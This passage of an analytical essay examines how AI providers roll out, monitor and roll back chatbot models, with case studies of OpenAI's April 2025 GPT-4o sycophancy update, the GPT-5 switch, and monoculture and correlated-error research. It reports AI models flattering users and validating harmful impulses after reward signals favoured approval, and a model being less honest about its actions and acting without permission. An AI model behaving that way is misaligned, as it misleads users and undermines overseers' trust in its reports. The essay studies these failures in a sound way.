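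Slow harm is different because exposure builds up before anyone has anything to report. Suppose a model gradually encourages a false belief, and people recognise this only after three weeks of daily use. In the one-day migration, 100 million people use the model for those three weeks. The 30-day migration reduces exposure by about a third, but 96% of users have moved by the time the provider detects the fault. A better plan would be to start with a small group and keep it small for longer than the harm takes to appear. Google similarly advises that, for jobs such as video encoding, the canary should last at least as long as one complete job.

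Keeping 1% of users on the new model for four weeks would add up to 28 million user-days on that model. But only the last week would produce reports, about seven in total, so the provider would have to investigate far fewer than 100. It could interview people in the group instead of waiting for complaints.

An attacker who finds a way to make a new model leak data has little reason to use it while only 1% of people have that model. On Apple's schedule, an attacker can download the update on the first day, study it and wait for everyone else to get it. A canary release that shows no problems is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such weakness. Testing by people who are paid to attack the model before release provides better evidence.

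### From crashes to tendencies

Much of this practice should work for AI models. A provider can give a new model to 1% of users, compare them with a control group, widen the release in steps and keep the old model running. Rollback is easier than it was for CrowdStrike because a chatbot's weights are on the provider's servers, so the provider can send the next message to the old model without anyone having to visit 8.5 million computers. But rollback doesn't undo what people have already done on the faulty model's advice or remove any code it wrote.

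An AI provider could repeat CrowdStrike's mistake with settings by staging new weights carefully but then changing the model's standing instructions, router or safety filters for everyone at once. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2's "Extended" thinking time was also a settings change.

The automatic checks are the hardest part to transfer to AI models. Crashes and failed requests are easy to count, but a model that flatters people or gives slightly worse medical advice still answers every question on time, so those checks don't detect the problem. Google warns that even in ordinary services, what counts as a problem isn't always objective. People may also rate flattering answers higher, so a check based on ratings could favour the faulty model. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 had this kind of fault.

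When a fault is a tendency, a provider has to measure it by comparing how often it occurs in the old and new models. Suppose 1% of the old model's answers encourage a harmful plan, and 1.2% of the new model's do. At 100 million answers a day, that difference amounts to 200,000 more harmful answers daily. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the provider would need to judge about 43,000 answers from each model. A large chatbot produces enough answers for this test in minutes. The difficulty is deciding beforehand what to look for and judging the answers accurately.

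The groups also need more care than they would in an app with no memory. If a router sends one message to the new model and the next to the old one, the old model continues a conversation that includes the new model's answer, which makes the two harder to compare. It is better to keep each account on one model. The first group should be chosen at random, as it is on Google Play. OpenAI staged GPT-6's release in a limited way by giving it to paying users one day before free users, but paying users may ask for different things, and a day is too short to find harm that develops slowly. A provider can hold back a model for longer, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer stage the release.

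Moving users slowly can also do harm, because a new model may correct serious faults in the old one, which the example above treats as harmless. People spend 1.5 billion user-days on the old model in a 30-day migration, compared with 50 million in a one-day migration. Similarly, a CrowdStrike customer who waits for a settings file is less protected in the meantime. A provider could reasonably move people quickly when it is correcting a known danger and can restore the old model within hours, and take longer over a change that mainly makes the model more pleasant to use.

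## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a faulty version reaches all users in two days

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model. OpenAI had tested the new version and a small group of users had liked it, but it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI moved everyone back to the previous version early the next week.

Most of what is known comes from two OpenAI reports, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025). *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) adds details from interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

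### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Sam Altman announced that the company had "improved both intelligence and personality". The update went only to ChatGPT, not the API, according to Neowin (2025), so other companies' apps built on GPT-4o did not receive it. The release note mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds", which BGR criticised as too vague.

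Users complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one person jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential.

OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly while the faulty version was still running. On Monday it began the rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. Altman said on Tuesday that free users were back on the old version and that paying users would follow later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

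Detection therefore took about three days from the start of the rollout, or two from its completion. The response took about another two days. OpenAI gave few clock times, so these figures could be off by several hours.

Exposure is harder to estimate because OpenAI reported 500 million weekly users but no daily figure. The estimates in the table are based on three assumptions: 200 million people used GPT-4o each day, each step began at noon, and the rollout and rollback each took 24 hours at an even pace.

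| Period | What was happening | Exposure in user-days |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday to Friday | Rollout | 100 million |
| Friday to Sunday | Everyone has the new version; OpenAI monitors it | 400 million |
| Sunday to Monday | OpenAI has recognised the fault and changes the system prompt at midnight | 200 million |
| Monday to Tuesday | Rollback | 100 million |
| Total | | 800 million |

The total would be 600 million user-days with 150 million daily users, and 1.2 billion with 300 million. If the new system prompt removed half the flattery, that was equivalent to avoiding about 100 million user-days. An instant rollback at noon on Sunday would have avoided 300 million user-days, but 500 million had already occurred by then.

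These totals may be too high, since some paying users had selected other models and free users who reached their limit on GPT-4o got a smaller one. A user-day also counts the same whether someone asks for a recipe or talks to ChatGPT for six hours. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove ChatGPT caused those outcomes, but heavy users would have received far more of the flattery.

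### How ratings can reward flattery

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to seek a person's approval at the expense of accuracy or usefulness. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* notes that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who judge its answers, so that the answers look better without being better. OpenAI found that the April version also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This could be especially harmful to someone deciding whether to stop taking a medicine.

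OpenAI trains a model for ChatGPT first on good example answers and then with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

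An example with invented scores shows how this could happen. Someone asks about a weak business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one. The frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the total rewards are:

- frank answer: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w* = 0.8 − 0.3*w*
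- flattering answer: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.5 + 0.4*w*

The flattering answer scores higher than the frank one once *w* exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. At a weight of 0.25, the frank answer still scores higher, by 0.725 to 0.6. If OpenAI adds two signals of that weight that favour flattery equally, their combined weight is 0.5 and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65. A developer who tested each signal separately would have approved both. This fits OpenAI's account that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem together.

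OpenAI called this an early assessment and has not published the actual weights. Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler explanation, that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked. It is also unclear how new the use of user ratings in training was. In April OpenAI described them as an ordinary part of training, and in May it called them an additional signal that came with this update. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that the company had apparently not used ratings this way before, since it had been collecting them for years.

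### Why the checks did not stop the launch

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions, narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on some users. The most successful candidate, known internally as HH, became the April update.

**Offline tests** run a model on fixed sets of prompts, which in this case covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. HH generally did well, but none of OpenAI's launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI already knew about the problem, because its Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so OpenAI's lack of one was not due to a lack of methods.

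Safety tests could block a launch, but they focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users rather than on how the model responded to honest people with bad ideas. They also covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI measured deception and hallucination (a model's invention of false facts), but mostly to track progress, not to decide whether to release a model.

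**Expert trials** did produce a warning. OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found it too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI says that testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. The accounts differ on how clear the warning was, but in both, OpenAI's decision-makers heard that something was wrong and launched HH anyway.

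OpenAI released the new version, called HH, mainly because of small A/B tests. Like a canary release, an A/B test compares users of a new version with a control group. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both relied on the same kind of feedback, which can favour flattery. OpenAI also chose HH over the other candidates partly because of its A/B test results, which would have favoured the most flattering version. Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over its expert testers.

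### Whether a longer trial would have helped

A slower rollout using the same measures might well have missed the fault. Suppose 70% of users prefer HH in side-by-side comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million cuts the margin of error from about 3 percentage points to about 0.1, so the larger trial would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

But users complained within hours of the public release, and a longer trial might have drawn the same complaints. People may enjoy flattering answers at first but become irritated as they get more of them. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A trial of several weeks could have measured whether users stayed satisfied.

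The complaints and the good ratings may also have come from different people. Suppose one user in 10,000 writes a complaint each day. A trial with 1% of the assumed 200 million daily users would produce 200 complaints a day, while the average rating stayed high. Someone who read those 200 complaints and knew which version each person had could see the pattern. After the full release, users would write 20,000 complaints a day, many of them public, and OpenAI could hardly miss them.

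A trial might still produce fewer complaints per user than a full release. People in an A/B test may not know that their version is different, and people are more likely to notice flattery in their own conversations after seeing strangers complain about it.

The version before HH, called GG, provides some evidence about whether more time is enough to get a fault fixed. OpenAI released GG to all users in late March. Signs of trouble appeared that month, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to investigate, but GG remained the default for a month until HH replaced it. After the April failure, Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, which would include GG.

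OpenAI then rolled back to GG rather than to an even earlier version because it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted GG's system prompt, although OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) acknowledges that changing a prompt has less effect than further training.

So OpenAI did not withdraw a version with a milder form of the same fault, even after a month of use by everyone. The fault was more blatant in HH, and a few weeks' trial would probably have exposed it if OpenAI had asked participants for written comments and taken them seriously. Better measures would probably have helped more than more time. The expert testers had noticed the problem before the full release, when few users had been exposed to it.

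The amount of exposure also depends on what counts as the fault. GG, the version that the rollback restored, also flattered users, though less than HH did. If OpenAI made no other large change to GPT-4o before GPT-5 replaced it as the default on 7 August, people used GG for another 100 days. At 200 million users a day, that is 20 billion user-days, 25 times the estimate for HH.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died. These cases cover a longer period than the few days HH was in use, so they can't be attributed to that version. OpenAI would have had difficulty finding such cases in its own data because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress.

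### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, and it has announced many of them. In January 2026 it described a change to the default personality of GPT-5.2 Instant, and in March it said it had reduced teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. This is better than in August 2024, when OpenAI wrote that it could not tell users exactly how a new version's answers differed.

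But neither of the 2026 notes lists any limitations, and OpenAI records its updates in more than one place. Its model release notes mention the January cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time only in an entry dated 4 February. The June 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant appears in the separate ChatGPT release notes instead.

OpenAI had promised, only for some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model and give feedback before launch, but there is little sign of it. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that a list of "Alpha models" appeared in ChatGPT in September 2025, apparently by mistake, and soon vanished. In 2026 OpenAI offered a preview of GPT-5.6 to approved organisations through the API and its programming tool, Codex. The preview gave OpenAI more time for testing but did not reach the ordinary ChatGPT users who ask for personal advice.

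OpenAI also promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. In September 2026 it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about its actions than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead without permission (Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Deception was one of the behaviours OpenAI had named in May 2025, so the cancellation is good evidence that it kept the promise. But neither of Jain's reasons concerned flattery, and it is uncertain whether OpenAI would cancel a popular model for flattery alone.

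The promised sycophancy tests arrived with GPT-5. On a fixed set of prompts, where lower scores are better, the recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. OpenAI used A/B testing much better than it had in April, because it measured sycophancy directly in real conversations. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which fits the view of experts who told Fortune (2025) that small fixes would not be enough. A model trained this way could learn to score well while flattering people in ways the scoring system misses, much as HH had learned to get good ratings.

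By 2026 OpenAI was publishing more about emotional reliance than about sycophancy. *GPT-5.6* (2026), its safety report for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults that August, has no section on sycophancy. That report and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) both include simulated long conversations about emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm. These tests cover some of the most serious harms, but a model could pass them and still praise every business plan it's given. OpenAI may also run sycophancy tests without publishing the results.

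The August report also describes a conflict between offline and live results. In the simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's policy in 9.9% of its messages, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these rates are not typical of ordinary use. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable answers in online experiments and released the model. As in April 2025, it went ahead despite a warning from another check. This time, however, the live test measured harmful answers instead of approval, and OpenAI published the conflicting results and said it would investigate.

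## GPT-5, August 2025: one model replaces many

After the April rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default until 7 August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it and four other models from ChatGPT. Some users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within about a day, according to Futurism. The switch moved hundreds of millions of people to one new system, so it is a good case for studying whether sudden migration concentrates risk.

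### The launch and the router

GPT-5 was a system of several models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. It chooses based on the type of conversation, the question's complexity, whether the answer needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switch models by hand. Once people reach a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions of the models answer their questions.

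OpenAI began releasing GPT-5 to free users and most paying users on 7 August, and planned to release it to large organisations and universities a week later. This reversed the usual order of a staged rollout, because most of ChatGPT's users got the model first and the organisations could learn from the problems those users had.

GPT-5 had trouble from the start because its router failed. According to VentureBeat, Altman said the router was "out of commission for a chunk of the day", which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users could not easily tell whether a poor answer came from a broken router or a worse model. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) quotes a user who complained that the new version "struggles with reasoning", a problem that could have had either cause.

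Once the router worked, it moved many people to reasoning models they had not chosen. According to The Decoder, Altman said it had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If those figures count people, at least 6 million more of every 100 million free users were getting answers from reasoning models.

On 11 December OpenAI ended this automatic switching for its Free and Go plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. OpenAI said these users preferred the standard chat experience. The Decoder points out that reasoning models also cost more to run. Free users could still select reasoning manually, but fewer than 1% had used it before the router launched, so most of the increase in reasoning use probably disappeared. OpenAI had moved millions of people to a different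 kind of model and back within about four months.

The Decoder adds that free users also lost the router's special handling of conversations with signs of distress. The loss may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had said in October that GPT-5 Instant, the fast model, now handled these conversations as well as the reasoning model did. But by December the free default was GPT-5.2 Instant, which that claim did not cover.

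### The protest

The protesters used the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also found that 52% of the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" made claims about users' rights, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats this as suggestive because there are so few posts in the first group. The link may also be partly circular, since someone already thinking about rights is more likely to write "forced".

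*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its answers, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A post could count toward two reasons. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives or how to move to them.

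These people were trying to change OpenAI's decision rather than leave, unlike many who joined Claude the following spring. Lai argues that they thought of their companion as part of ChatGPT, so they could not take it to a rival. That is plausible, but people who had already left for Gemini had less reason to keep posting #keep4o, so the posts may underrepresent them.

Neither sample can show how many users objected. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and a hashtag meaning "keep 4o" attracts people who want to keep the model. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with the chatbot. If the share were 0.5% of 500 million people, that would be 2.5 million.

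About a week after the launch, Altman told reporters that OpenAI had learned what it meant to upgrade a product "for hundreds of millions of people in one day". He also said that ChatGPT was reaching a new high in users every day and that API traffic had doubled in 48 hours, OODA Loop reports. OpenAI could have concluded from total use alone that the launch was going well. Platformer reports that the company had assumed nearly everyone would be happy with a better model.

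### GPT-4o's retirement and later switches

Paying users kept GPT-4o for another six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users around that time, so 0.1% would be at most 900,000 people. The percentage understates demand because free users could not choose GPT-4o. If 5% of users were paying (a number invented for illustration), 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it.

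OpenAI kept GPT-4o in the API but removed the version people had been using in ChatGPT. Wu reports that developers could call that version as "chatgpt-4o-latest" until 17 February. The newest fixed version that remained was from November 2024.

The notice that users got before losing a model has varied widely:

| Model leaving ChatGPT | Notice or transition period | Who could use it until then |
|---|---|---|
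| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None | Everyone; paying users got it back |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days | Paying users |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, replaced as default in May 2026 | Three months | Paying users |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days | Paying users |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days | Paying users |
| GPT-5.6, December 2026 | About four weeks | Users of GPT-5.6 in ChatGPT |

Paying users could keep GPT-5.3 Instant for three months, which gave them time to adapt but also let them stay on a less accurate model. According to OpenAI figures reported by Axios, the successor, GPT-5.5 Instant, made 52.5% fewer false claims on high-stakes prompts about subjects such as medicine and law. Free users had no choice and got the new model at once.

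In the August 2026 switch, Free and Go users got GPT-5.6 Luna as their default, while Plus and Pro users got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. (The Next Web's *OpenAI removes the daily limit on free ChatGPT chats* says Luna became the default for everyone, but according to OpenAI this applies only to Free and Go.) Answers containing a factual error were 62% less common with Luna than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 68% less common with Sol. Free users therefore got more accurate answers than before, but would still see about 19% more answers with errors than Plus and Pro users asking the same questions.

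OpenAI also removed the limit on free text chats that month, which could increase people's contact with a faulty model without adding any user-days.

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default for 451 days before GPT-5 replaced it. According to the timeline in 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*, ChatGPT's everyday model over the next year went from GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Instant and 5.5 Instant, an average of about ten weeks each. People have less time to become attached to a model when it is replaced sooner, but OpenAI also has less time to find harms that develop slowly.

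### How attachment slows replacement and rollback

Some of the qualities people liked in GPT-4o were related to its faults. OpenAI described GPT-5 as "less effusively agreeable", which some users felt as a loss. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that users' attachment to a model is itself a safety concern, since a model tuned to their emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Such a fault is harder to remove than a bug that causes crashes, because some users exposed to it will campaign to keep the model.

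Some of Lai's posts came from people whose working methods had stopped functioning, and the router was broken on launch day. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* therefore oversimplifies when it discusses the protest as grief rather than a rational judgement that ChatGPT had become less capable. The two kinds of complaint arrived together, which made monitoring harder. Suppose a switch produces 50,000 complaints from people who miss the old model and 500 about a new fault. A random sample of 100 complaints would contain, on average, one report of the fault.

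Users' attachment to a model can delay a switch away from it, whether to a newer model or back to an older one. If OpenAI had found a serious fault in GPT-5 three months after its release, returning everyone to GPT-4o would have again disrupted people who had rebuilt their work around GPT-5 or come to prefer it, and would also have restored GPT-4o's faults.

If a model people are attached to is faulty, withdrawing it may not end their exposure to the fault. In February 2026, some users were building their own versions of GPT-4o, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Anyone who does this through the API is still using OpenAI's servers, but with instructions and safeguards that OpenAI did not write.

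Longer notice would address many of the protesters' complaints, but a provider may have to withdraw a dangerous model within hours. It could promise months of notice for ordinary retirements and state in advance which faults would justify faster withdrawal. It could also help by keeping the previous model running for a while after each switch, as OpenAI did for paying users in May 2026.

### Whether GPT-5 concentrated use

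Before GPT-5, most ChatGPT users were presumably already on one model, the default GPT-4o, since only 7% of Plus users and under 1% of free users had been using reasoning models. GPT-5's router then spread use between two models more evenly than users had when choosing for themselves.

The launch created concentration in other ways. Every model in the new system was new to the public, so a fault that testing had missed could reach nearly everyone in the same week. The router was a single point of failure, so a breakdown there could affect the whole system. With the old models gone, users who distrusted GPT-5 could not return to a model they knew without leaving ChatGPT.

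The switch also affected Apple's products. Siri and Apple's writing tools can pass requests to ChatGPT, and 9to5Mac reports that these requests moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with that autumn's software. Someone who used Siri to check an answer from ChatGPT could therefore be asking the same model again.

### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Researchers call this kind of dependence algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose it all to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that decisions can get worse when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, even if nothing unexpected happens.

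In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a more accurate ranking from a shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest candidate left on its list. If both use the algorithm, the second firm always gets the algorithm's second choice. If the second firm uses its own evaluator instead, it gets an independent ranking, which may put a different person first.

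The fresh opinion helps if the following condition holds, where π and σ are two independent rankings of equal accuracy and π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates that π puts first and second:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

When the two rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second choice. The second firm would then do better with an independent ranking than with a copy of the first firm's.

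As the algorithm becomes slightly more accurate than the humans, the gain in accuracy eventually just offsets the loss of independence, and each firm prefers the algorithm whatever the other does. But a firm that hires first with a better ranking leaves weaker candidates for the other, and neither firm considers this effect when it chooses. Under a second condition, that a more accurate competitor leaves worse candidates on average, both firms adopt the algorithm and hire worse people overall than if both had used humans.

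This result applies where users compete for the same things, as employers do for job candidates, so it has little bearing on two people who ask ChatGPT how to cook rice. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on how much harm the effect can do in one model of a hiring market, and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there. The simpler worry, that one fault affects everybody, is more relevant when a provider switches the default model.

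*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to measure a related problem, whether different systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. Suppose two medical chatbots each give bad advice to 10% of patients. If their failures were independent, 1% of patients would get bad advice from both. If 4% do, the ratio is 4, and a second opinion is much less useful than it appears.

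The 2022 paper "Picking on the Same Person" tested whether systems built from the same parts fail the same people more often. Systems trained on the same data reliably did. Results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed and depended on how developers had adapted it. The many apps that call one OpenAI model through the API may share its faults, but different adaptations could make those faults affect different people.

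### How often different models make the same mistake

Using models from several companies gives less protection if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33% of the time.

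More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. After accounting for accuracy, Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points on those questions. A person who leaves ChatGPT for another leading chatbot may therefore avoid fewer errors than expected.

Two later studies found similar patterns in practical tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models tested was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote among them was right on only 84.3%, lower than the best single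 model's 90.5%.

The choice of baseline affects how alarming these numbers are. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically depending on how independent models are assumed to behave and which models are compared. The 33% baseline ignores that some questions are hard for every model and some wrong answers are more plausible than others. If nearly every model that misses a question picks answer B, two models can both pick B without having anything unusual in common.

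Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for wrong answers that tempt many models. For each pair among 38 models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often models that got a question wrong would agree on it. The average pair still failed together more often than chance. They also measured how different the models were by testing how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their texts. Even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance, but their excess was about half that of the most similar pairs (0.086 compared with 0.167, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum).

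Nearly all of these tests use questions with a known answer. The faults in this case and the previous one were different because they came from one company's decisions about a particular release. Claude and Gemini did not become more flattering in the last week of April 2025, and their users were unaffected when GPT-5's router broke. Access to rival models probably protects users better against a bad release than against a common misconception.

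### One model or ten

To see the benefits and limits of using several models, suppose each model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw that affects all its users. If everyone uses one model, there is a 2% chance that everyone is affected and a 98% chance that nobody is, so on average 2% of people are affected.

Now divide the same people equally among ten models whose flaws are independent. The average is still 2%. For half or more of the people to be affected, at least five models must have a flaw, and the chance of that is

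Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁰⁻ᵏ, added up from *k* = 5 to 10,

which is about 7 in 10 million. But the chance that at least one model has a flaw rises to 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Ten models make a disaster for everyone very unlikely and smaller incidents much more common.

Shared errors remove much of that benefit. Suppose some flaws come from a common source, such as the same training data, and affect all ten models. Each model's total risk stays at 2%, and only the shared part changes.

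| Arrangement | Average share affected | Chance that half or more are affected | Chance of at least one incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ten independent models | 2% | Under 1 in a million | 18.3% |
| Ten models, a tenth of the risk shared | 2% | 0.2% | 16.8% |
| Ten models, half of the risk shared | 2% | 1% | 10.6% |

If the models share only a tenth of their risk, a very large incident is about 2,700 times more likely than with independent models, though still a tenth as likely as with a single model. Nobody knows which row is closest to the real market. The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found can't be converted into a share of common risk, because it concerns wrong answers to individual questions, not flaws in whole models.

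The equal shares are also unrealistic. In Zou's 2026 survey, 58% of US users of AI assistants relied mainly on ChatGPT. If they all use one model, the chance that half or more of all users are affected is at least 2%, however many small rivals exist. OpenAI could then reduce the risk by running two different models for its users, as it began to do with Luna and Sol, but two sizes of the same model family probably share many flaws.

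### Why one model is easier to watch and fix

Overseeing ten models requires ten baselines and ten investigations, and each model produces fewer reports. This version of the rollout example keeps the same figures (100 million daily users, one recognised report per million user-days, action after 100 reports, two days for the fix) but assumes that everyone has already moved.

With one model, detection takes a day. Exposure is 100 million user-days before detection and 200 million during the response, or 300 million in total. If the same people are split evenly among ten models and one has the fault, that model has 10 million daily users, so detection takes ten days. Exposure is still 100 million user-days before detection but only 20 million during the response, or 120 million in total.

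With ten models, each incident is smaller, but there are more of them. One model with a 2% risk averages 0.02 incidents and an expected exposure of 6 million user-days, while ten such models average 0.2 incidents and 24 million user-days. On these assumptions, spreading users across ten models quadruples expected exposure because every provider has to collect its own 100 reports.

A shared flaw is worse still if the providers do not talk to each other. If all ten models have the flaw and each provider takes ten days to recognise it, exposure reaches 1.2 billion user-days. If the providers pool their reports, they can detect it in a day, and exposure falls to 300 million user-days, the same as with one model.

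Whether one model is safer therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a fault does the same damage to each person no matter how many others it affects, a single well-monitored model with a fast rollback may be the better choice. Ten models are better if the harm grows faster than the number of people affected, for example if hospitals everywhere got the same wrong dose on the same day and none could take the others' patients. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) similarly argues that some objections to monoculture have force but do not settle the matter in general, and that more consistent decisions are an achievable benefit.

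### A capacity failure in one GPT-5.2 fleet

A failure may affect only some of a model's users, because a provider may serve them from separate groups of computers, called fleets. On 10 February 2026, three days before GPT-4o's retirement, one of the fleets that ran GPT-5.2 for paying users could not keep up with demand. OpenAI reports that conversations failed at a higher rate from 8:03 to 9:48 a.m. Pacific time.

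OpenAI had earlier moved some serving engines, the programs that run the model, and its capacity had not fully recovered. When traffic rose that morning, requests began to fail. Software often retries failed requests automatically, which adds to the load, so OpenAI turned off some retries. It also added capacity and rejected some requests so that others could succeed.

Some of the capacity that OpenAI borrowed from other plans was set up differently and did not work with the fleet. This caused further errors and briefly affected the Go plan, which the original shortage had not reached. Separate fleets had kept the failure from spreading, but the repair partly undid that protection. OpenAI now plans stricter checks before it moves capacity between plans.

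A large rollback would also move many users at once. To return everyone to GPT-4o in August 2025, OpenAI would have needed enough computers set up to run the old model for hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers in about a day, and Altman said a week later that the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that run its models.

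## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: a release held back in stages

In August 2025 OpenAI gave GPT-5 to most ChatGPT users at once. A year later it was far more cautious with GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, which could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems. OpenAI delayed Astra for several weeks, then released it on 3 September 2026, first to a limited set of organisations in its cyber-defence programme. Paying subscribers complained, and about 30 hours later OpenAI announced access for them too.

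### The delay before the release

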